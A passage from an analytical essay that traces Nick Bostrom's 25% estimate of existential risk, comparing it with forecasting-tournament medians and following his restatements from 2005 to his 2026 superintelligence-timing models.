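The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. They also barely influenced each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier to get away with when forecasts won't be tested for decades.

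In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, recalling hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week. Better conversations might have changed more minds, but two well-informed groups shared their arguments for four months and still differed by a factor of six in their estimates of the probability of extinction. If there is one degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold, their debate did not reveal it.

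The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high probabilities for disasters caused by AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and diseases. Knowing about computers is little help in judging the danger from diseases, so these numbers probably partly reflect a general feeling that the world is fragile or robust. Bostrom weighed a wide range of dangers in a single judgment, and his own outlook could have affected the figure without his noticing.

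The sample also had problems. One commenter on the announcement reports that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another, quoting the full study, says that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement, so the experts may have been more worried than their colleagues elsewhere.

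In a survey of the public, people gave answers about a million times lower when the researchers asked for the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they asked for a percentage. People who see a percentage sign seem to pick a number between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute expected a much weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were used to thinking about probabilities, but the institute had not tested this. Bostrom also thought in percentages. His example of a probability much smaller than 25% was 1%, which is not especially small to someone thinking in odds.

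By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these, and both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, though, neither beat a simple rule of predicting that everything would stay the same, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast of the whole group was substantially more accurate than a typical member's, which supports the case for asking more than one person.

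Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. This is a weak reason to be wary of the superforecasters' low figure for extinction, much of which came from AI. It is weak because someone who misjudges how quickly machines will learn mathematics can still be right about whether they will kill everyone.

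The researchers most wanted to know whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long term. They found no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so we can't use accuracy so far to decide whether to believe the 6% or the 1%. More questions will come due in 2030. One asks whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

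*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, while accepting that the tournament's forecasts may be wrong. The tournament is also better evidence about existential risk as a whole than the Oxford poll or one person's opinion, and it counts strongly against the claim that the risk of extinction this century is 25%. Bostrom's claim is harder to test against the tournament. The table below shows how long the cumulative risk of extinction would take to reach 25% under each median forecast, assuming a constant yearly risk.

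| Source of the median | Extinction by 2100 | Time for extinction alone to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll, 2008 | 19% | about 125 years |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% | about 360 years |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | about 2,200 years |

Even the superforecasters' 1% is compatible with Bostrom's minimum of 25% if the danger continues for long enough. But Bostrom suspected that humanity was approaching a critical phase, and if the danger falls sharply after that phase, the totals implied by these forecasts will stop growing well before they reach 25%. An expert who held the median view and expected such a fall would have to assign up to 19 percentage points to disasters that leave survivors in order to reach Bostrom's minimum. Crunches that follow a catastrophe could account for some of this, since the experts thought catastrophe considerably more likely than extinction. Most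 of it would probably have to come from shrieks and whimpers, which need not kill anyone, and forecasts of deaths contain almost no information about those.

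## What Bostrom said about the number afterwards

Bostrom repeated the 25% figure several times in the years after 2002, though rarely in quite the same form. By 2013 he was citing other people's estimates instead. When an interviewer asked him for a probability on stage in 2019, he didn't give one.

### Four restatements, 2005 to 2009

In July 2005 Bostrom gave a TED talk, *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (Bostrom, 2005), about what he considered humanity's three biggest problems, in this order: death, existential risk, and the fact that life is rarely as wonderful as it could be. In the transcript on the English-learning site HOPE English, he calls the probability of existential disaster very difficult to estimate and says there have been only four recent studies. He says that in one of them, his own "long paper", he called it a mistake to assign a probability below 20%.

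In his TED talk, Bostrom gave the figure as 20% instead of the paper's 25%. He didn't explain the lower number, and it was probably a slip, because he gave 25% again in print six months later. He seems to have made another slip in the same passage, when he credited the philosopher John Leslie with a 50% chance that we will fail to survive this century. In later versions he cites Leslie for 30% over five centuries. He told the audience to take the exact figures "with a big grain of salt". The talk has more than a million views on TED's page, so many people may know the figure as 20%.

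Bostrom's closest restatement of the original is in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom 2006), published in January 2006 in *Global Agenda*, the World Economic Forum's annual magazine. He says he had argued in 2001 that it would be misguided to set the probability below 25%. He leaves out the words "subjective opinion" and the remark that the best estimate may be considerably higher. A few lines later, though, he adds that all attempts to quantify existential risk involve "a large helping of subjective judgment".

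The same article says that existing nuclear stockpiles are probably too small to cause human extinction, even in an all-out war. This clarifies his loosely worded remark about today's arsenals at the Singularity Summit that year. Yet in 2002 he had ranked nuclear war second among the bangs. He didn't necessarily have to lower the 25% because of this, but he repeated it without saying whether he had reconsidered it.

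At the summit, Bostrom shortened the claim to "I said 25%", which turns his minimum into an estimate. He then said that all such numbers, his own included, were "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent". That is a much stronger disclaimer than calling the figure a subjective opinion, because nobody can be misguided for disagreeing with an arbitrary number. But he made the remark casually, in a talk that also made fun of American attention spans, and "to some extent" softens it. He plainly still believed the risk was high.

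The fourth restatement is in "The Future of Humanity", a 2009 book chapter. Bostrom writes there that the 2002 paper called it misguided to assign a probability of less than 25% to existential disaster "in this century", but the paper does not include that time limit.

| Occasion | Leslie | Rees | Posner | Bostrom on his own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talk, July 2005 | 50%, this century | 50%, apparently this century | "significant" (not named) | At least 20% |
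| *Global Agenda*, January 2006 | Over 30%, next 500 years | At best even odds for "our present civilization" this century | "greater than is commonly supposed" | At least 25% |
| Singularity Summit, 2006 | 30%, next 500 years | 50%, next 100 years | "significant" | 25% |
| "The Future of Humanity", 2009 | 30%, next 500 years | At best even odds that we survive this century | "significant" | At least 25%, this century |

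### Leslie, Rees and Posner

Martin Rees was Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Richard Posner was an American judge and legal scholar. Both, like Leslie, had published books about catastrophe. Bostrom's 25% looks moderate beside their opinions, since it is half of Rees's figure and close to Leslie's.

But the three numbers describe different events. Leslie's is the probability of human extinction. Rees was writing about whether our present civilisation would last until 2100, as Bostrom's quotation in *Global Agenda* shows. By 2009 Bostrom had shortened this to whether "we shall survive", which sounds as if it were about extinction. If a civilisation collapsed and its survivors built another, that would be an endurable disaster by the 2002 definition. Suppose someone agrees with Rees that the chance of collapse is 50%, but thinks only one collapse in ten would be permanent. If she sees no other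 dangers, she would put the probability of existential disaster at 5%.

Bostrom also notes in the 2009 chapter that Leslie's 30% rests partly on the doomsday argument, which Bostrom himself thought failed. Anyone who agreed with him about that should have trusted the figure less. He doesn't say how much of the 30% would remain without the argument.

Posner gave no number, which left Bostrom's own figure as the only probability of existential disaster as he had defined it. The list is reasonable evidence that several intelligent people had looked into the subject and were worried, but it provides very little support for 25% over 10%.

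In 2005 Bostrom nevertheless told his audience that everybody who had studied the question agreed that the risk was substantial. He was referring to four people, including himself, and he said much the same on the three later occasions.

### Publication bias

Bostrom pointed out in *Global Agenda* that this consensus could be skewed if people who believe the risk is larger are more likely to publish books about it. By 2009 he acknowledged that this publication bias might be "responsible for these alarming opinions".

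To see how strong the effect can be, suppose 100 people think carefully about existential risk. Ninety of them arrive at 2% and ten at 40%, so the average is 5.8%. Three of the ten write books, but only one of the ninety does, because most of them see no reason to spend years on something so unlikely. A reader who finds all four books, each giving its author's honest estimate, will see an average of 30.5%.

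A library may hold mainly the opinions of people who were alarmed enough to write, just as the fishing net in *Anthropic Bias* catches only fish too big to slip through its mesh.

Bostrom raises the problem of publication bias but sets it aside rather quickly. He writes in 2009 that it is "nevertheless unsettling" that those who have done research in the area seem to agree. But if publication bias is strong, we should expect the authors to agree whether the risk is large or small, so their agreement isn't evidence of which it is. This is an objection only to counting authors as evidence, not to the arguments in the books, which a reader can judge directly.

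The obvious remedy is to ask people who haven't chosen to write about the subject. The 2008 Oxford poll did this only to a small extent, because its participants were self-selected.

Bostrom also had a fallback argument that didn't depend on the consensus. In 2002 he said the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were about 1%. He said the same of 5% or 1% in *Global Agenda*, and of 2% or 1% at the summit. This argument hardly changed while his main figure varied.

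### What "this century" adds

The 2009 version is a stronger claim than the original, because a risk of existential disaster of at least 25% this century implies a risk of at least 25% overall, but not the reverse. Suppose someone expects a 20% risk this century and a further 6.25% risk if humanity gets through it. The chance of avoiding disaster altogether is then 0.8 × 0.9375, or 75%, so the total risk is exactly 25%, which meets the 2002 minimum, but the 20% risk this century falls short of the 2009 one.

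The difference grows if the danger continues at a steady rate. With a 25% risk in every century, the chance of at least one disaster in five centuries is:

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

If the 25% is instead spread over all five centuries, the risk in each one is:

1 − 0.75^(1/5) ≈ 0.056

| Claim, assuming a constant risk | Risk per century | Risk over five centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 25% in each century | 25% | 76% |
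| 25% over five centuries | 5.6% | 25% |
| Leslie's 30% over five centuries | 6.9% | 30% |

The time limit therefore changes how Bostrom compares with Leslie. If Bostrom had meant 25% over five centuries, his minimum would be a little below Leslie's estimate. As a figure for one century, it is more than three and a half times the risk that Leslie's estimate implies for a century at a constant rate. In the 2009 chapter, Bostrom calls Rees "even more pessimistic" than Leslie, a description that also fits Bostrom's own figure.

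Bostrom didn't assume a constant risk, however. If nearly all of the danger falls in the critical phase he thought humanity might be approaching, and that phase ends before 2100, adding "in this century" changes the probability very little.

He may therefore have been stating in 2009 what he had already meant in 2002, and he continued to expect the main dangers fairly soon. Gizmodo's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?* excerpts a 2012 interview with *The Atlantic* in which he links the biggest risks to technologies we might develop "perhaps later this century". The "perhaps" allows for a later date, and if machine superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology were likely to arrive only after 2100, much of the risk would also come after 2100.

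Bostrom may also have added the words by accident while summarising four authors in a few lines, two of whom had given a time period. He doesn't explain the addition, and he presents it as what the earlier paper said, which is inaccurate. If he meant it as a new claim, it needed an argument about when the dangerous technologies would arrive, and the chapter has none.

The 2009 version is also harder to reconcile with the later forecasts. An expert with the median view in the 2022 tournament could reach the 2002 minimum by counting disasters in later centuries, but would have to raise their estimate for this century by 19 percentage points to reach the 2009 minimum.

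### Other people's estimates in 2013

Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* cites the 2002 paper for the definition of existential risk but doesn't mention the 25%. Bostrom writes that estimates of 10–20% for the total risk in this century are "fairly typical" among people who have examined the issue. He adds that these estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement, and that the most reasonable one "might be substantially higher or lower".

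The words "or lower" are new. In 2002 he mentioned only that the best estimate might be higher. In 2009 he allowed that it might be well below 10%, which is hard to reconcile, at least for this century, with calling anything under 25% misguided. He doesn't say that he has changed his mind, but he doesn't defend the old figure either, and it looks as though he no longer wanted to insist on it.

A footnote cites two sources for estimates of the risk. The first is the Oxford poll, which had a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100, though Bostrom warns that its respondents may not represent experts in general. The second is the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change published by the British government in 2006.

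The Stern Review gave less weight to benefits in the distant future, partly because there may be nobody left to enjoy them. It used a probability of extinction of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance that humanity survives 100 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, and the chance of extinction is 9.5%.

The small yearly risk used in an influential official document adds up to an alarming one over time. But the figure was an input to a calculation about discounting, and Bostrom doesn't present it as the result of a study of hazards, so it isn't independent confirmation that the risk is about 10%.

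Both figures also cover only extinction, while the 10–20% is meant to cover every kind of existential risk. Someone who accepted either figure and also worried about permanent stagnation or a badly flawed future would have to give a higher total.

At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year, the risk of extinction reaches 25% after about 290 years. That rate is compatible with Bostrom's 2002 minimum, which had no deadline, provided the danger lasts that long. It is too low for his 2009 minimum unless other kinds of disaster add more than 15 percentage points within the century.

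In the version of *Existential Risks FAQ* on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, Bostrom wrote that the total risk of existential disaster is "not possible to quantify rigorously" (Bostrom, 2013). He then repeated the range of 10–20% and the warning that the truth might be higher or lower.

This is a good reason not to present any figure as a scientific result, but it doesn't explain why he stopped giving his own opinion, since he had never claimed that the 25% was rigorous. Another answer in the same FAQ may help explain this. He writes there that "blustering doomsayers are harmful" because false alarms make people less responsive to real dangers, and he mentions Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome as possible examples of overconfident predictions based on science. He doesn't connect this with his own number, but his institute wanted governments to listen, so it had reason to be careful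 about publicizing a frightening estimate from its director.

The number had also become less important to his argument. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom writes that "perhaps the strongest reason" for judging the total risk significant is the size of what is at stake. He means that even a small probability can matter a great deal in practice. Taken literally, his wording is mistaken, because the value of a thing doesn't make its loss more likely.

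He supports this with a calculation. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length are possible. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Someone who gives little weight to people who may never exist will reject the calculation, and Bostrom acknowledges in the FAQ that thoughtful people disagree about the underlying moral questions.

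### The 81% chance of survival

In May 2015 Carinne Piekema visited the institute and saw a graph on a whiteboard in its meeting area. Members had marked on it their personal estimates of the chance that humanity would die out within 100 years. Some were optimistic, and the highest was 40%. Piekema (2015) describes the graph in *Putting Odds on Humanity's Extinction* but doesn't say who made which mark.

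In the article, Bostrom also told Piekema that the result of the Oxford poll was "obviously disturbing", but that it still left an "81% chance of it not happening". He got this figure by subtracting the poll's 19% from 100%. Quoting it as his own estimate of humanity's chance of survival would mistake the conference's median for his opinion.

Like the poll, the whiteboard marks covered only extinction, but they show that people who worked together every day and had read much the same literature still disagreed widely.

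### "Frightened optimist"

By April 2019 Bostrom was describing the danger with an image he had used briefly in the 2013 paper. In *How civilization could destroy itself* (Bostrom, 2019), a conversation with TED's curator, Chris Anderson, he compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea or a technology. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody can put a black ball back because, as he says in Amara's subtitles to the conversation, "we can invent, but we can't uninvent".

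The urn shows how a small risk can build up. Suppose, for illustration, that each major new technology has a 1% chance of being a black ball. After 29 draws, the chance of having drawn at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%. After 100 draws, it is about 63%. If humanity keeps drawing and does nothing to protect itself, the total risk approaches certainty for any fixed chance above zero. But no one knows what fraction of the balls are black, or whether any are.

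Bostrom also says that a black ball need not be fatal if society changes first. He discusses four responses: limiting technological development, reducing the number of people who would use a technology destructively, policing everyone far more closely, and strengthening global governance. The probability of disaster therefore depends on what people do, so any single estimate of it has to include a guess about their choices.

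At the end of the conversation, Anderson asked how likely it was that we are doomed. Bostrom gave no probability. He first joked that ageing dooms each of us anyway, then said the probability depends on whom you ask, because an old person will probably die of natural causes first, while a young one may have a hundred years ahead. He said it also depends on how bad an event must be to count. According to Video Highlight's summary, he set the threshold for civilisational devastation at a billion deaths or a 50% fall in world economic output. He told Anderson he could put him down as a "frightened optimist".

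The reasons are sound, but they don't fully explain why Bostrom gave no figure. A war that killed a billion people would pass the new threshold even if humanity later recovered completely, whereas in 2002 he would have called it endurable. Devastation in this sense should therefore be much more likely than existential disaster, and an answer that didn't say which he meant would have been confusing. But he could have given a figure for the threshold he had just named, as he had in 2002 with a definition at least as complicated.

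He used the same phrase that year in IAI's *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, when the interviewer asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about superintelligence. He says that he resists the choice because each label suggests someone naive and biased in one direction. That objection doesn't apply to giving a number, since a person can put the probability at 25% or 40% without being either hopeful or despairing.

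### The probability of doom as a variable

In his 2026 working paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom included the probability of doom in his equations but did not settle on a value for it. In 2005 he had named death as humanity's first big problem and existential risk as its second. In the 2026 paper he weighed the two against each other from the standpoint of people already alive.

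The simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

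(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years, for 60 in all, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% is a break-even point, so someone can accept the calculation whether they think the real risk is 5% or 90%. Bostrom does call the risk "substantial". *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, an interview published after the paper, introduces the idea as accepting "a small chance" of annihilation. That understates the idea, because under the model a very large chance would be acceptable too.

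Bostrom's 25% covered every kind of existential disaster from every cause, while *x* is the chance that one particular technology kills everyone at once. If *x* were also 25%, going ahead would leave an expected 1,050 years in the main case, and 45 years in the case where success brings only 20 extra years. Both are more than 40, so on these assumptions the probability that Bostrom used in 2002 to argue for caution would favour going ahead.

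The more detailed models include the option of delaying launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. In these models, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher, it tends to be better to wait, in most cases for less than ten years. If the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, it is best never to launch.

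The size of the probability therefore affects the advice much more than it did in 2002. People could follow maxipok if they knew only which action left the smaller chance of disaster, but to use the 2026 tables they have to supply a starting risk and a rate of safety progress. Bostrom gives a range of values for both, calls some of them "perhaps unrealistically extreme", and doesn't say which he believes.

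He also sets aside simulation theory and reasoning about observers, which supplied most of his indirect arguments in 2002. He still considers them "relevant and important", but they are harder to handle, and he thought including them from the start would obscure simpler points. He leaves out future generations as well, though in his 2005 TED talk he said that if they count as much as we do, reducing existential risk is the only thing we should focus on.

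In a note introducing the paper on an online forum, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He had also planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk, but left that for future work, which he says "might never get done".
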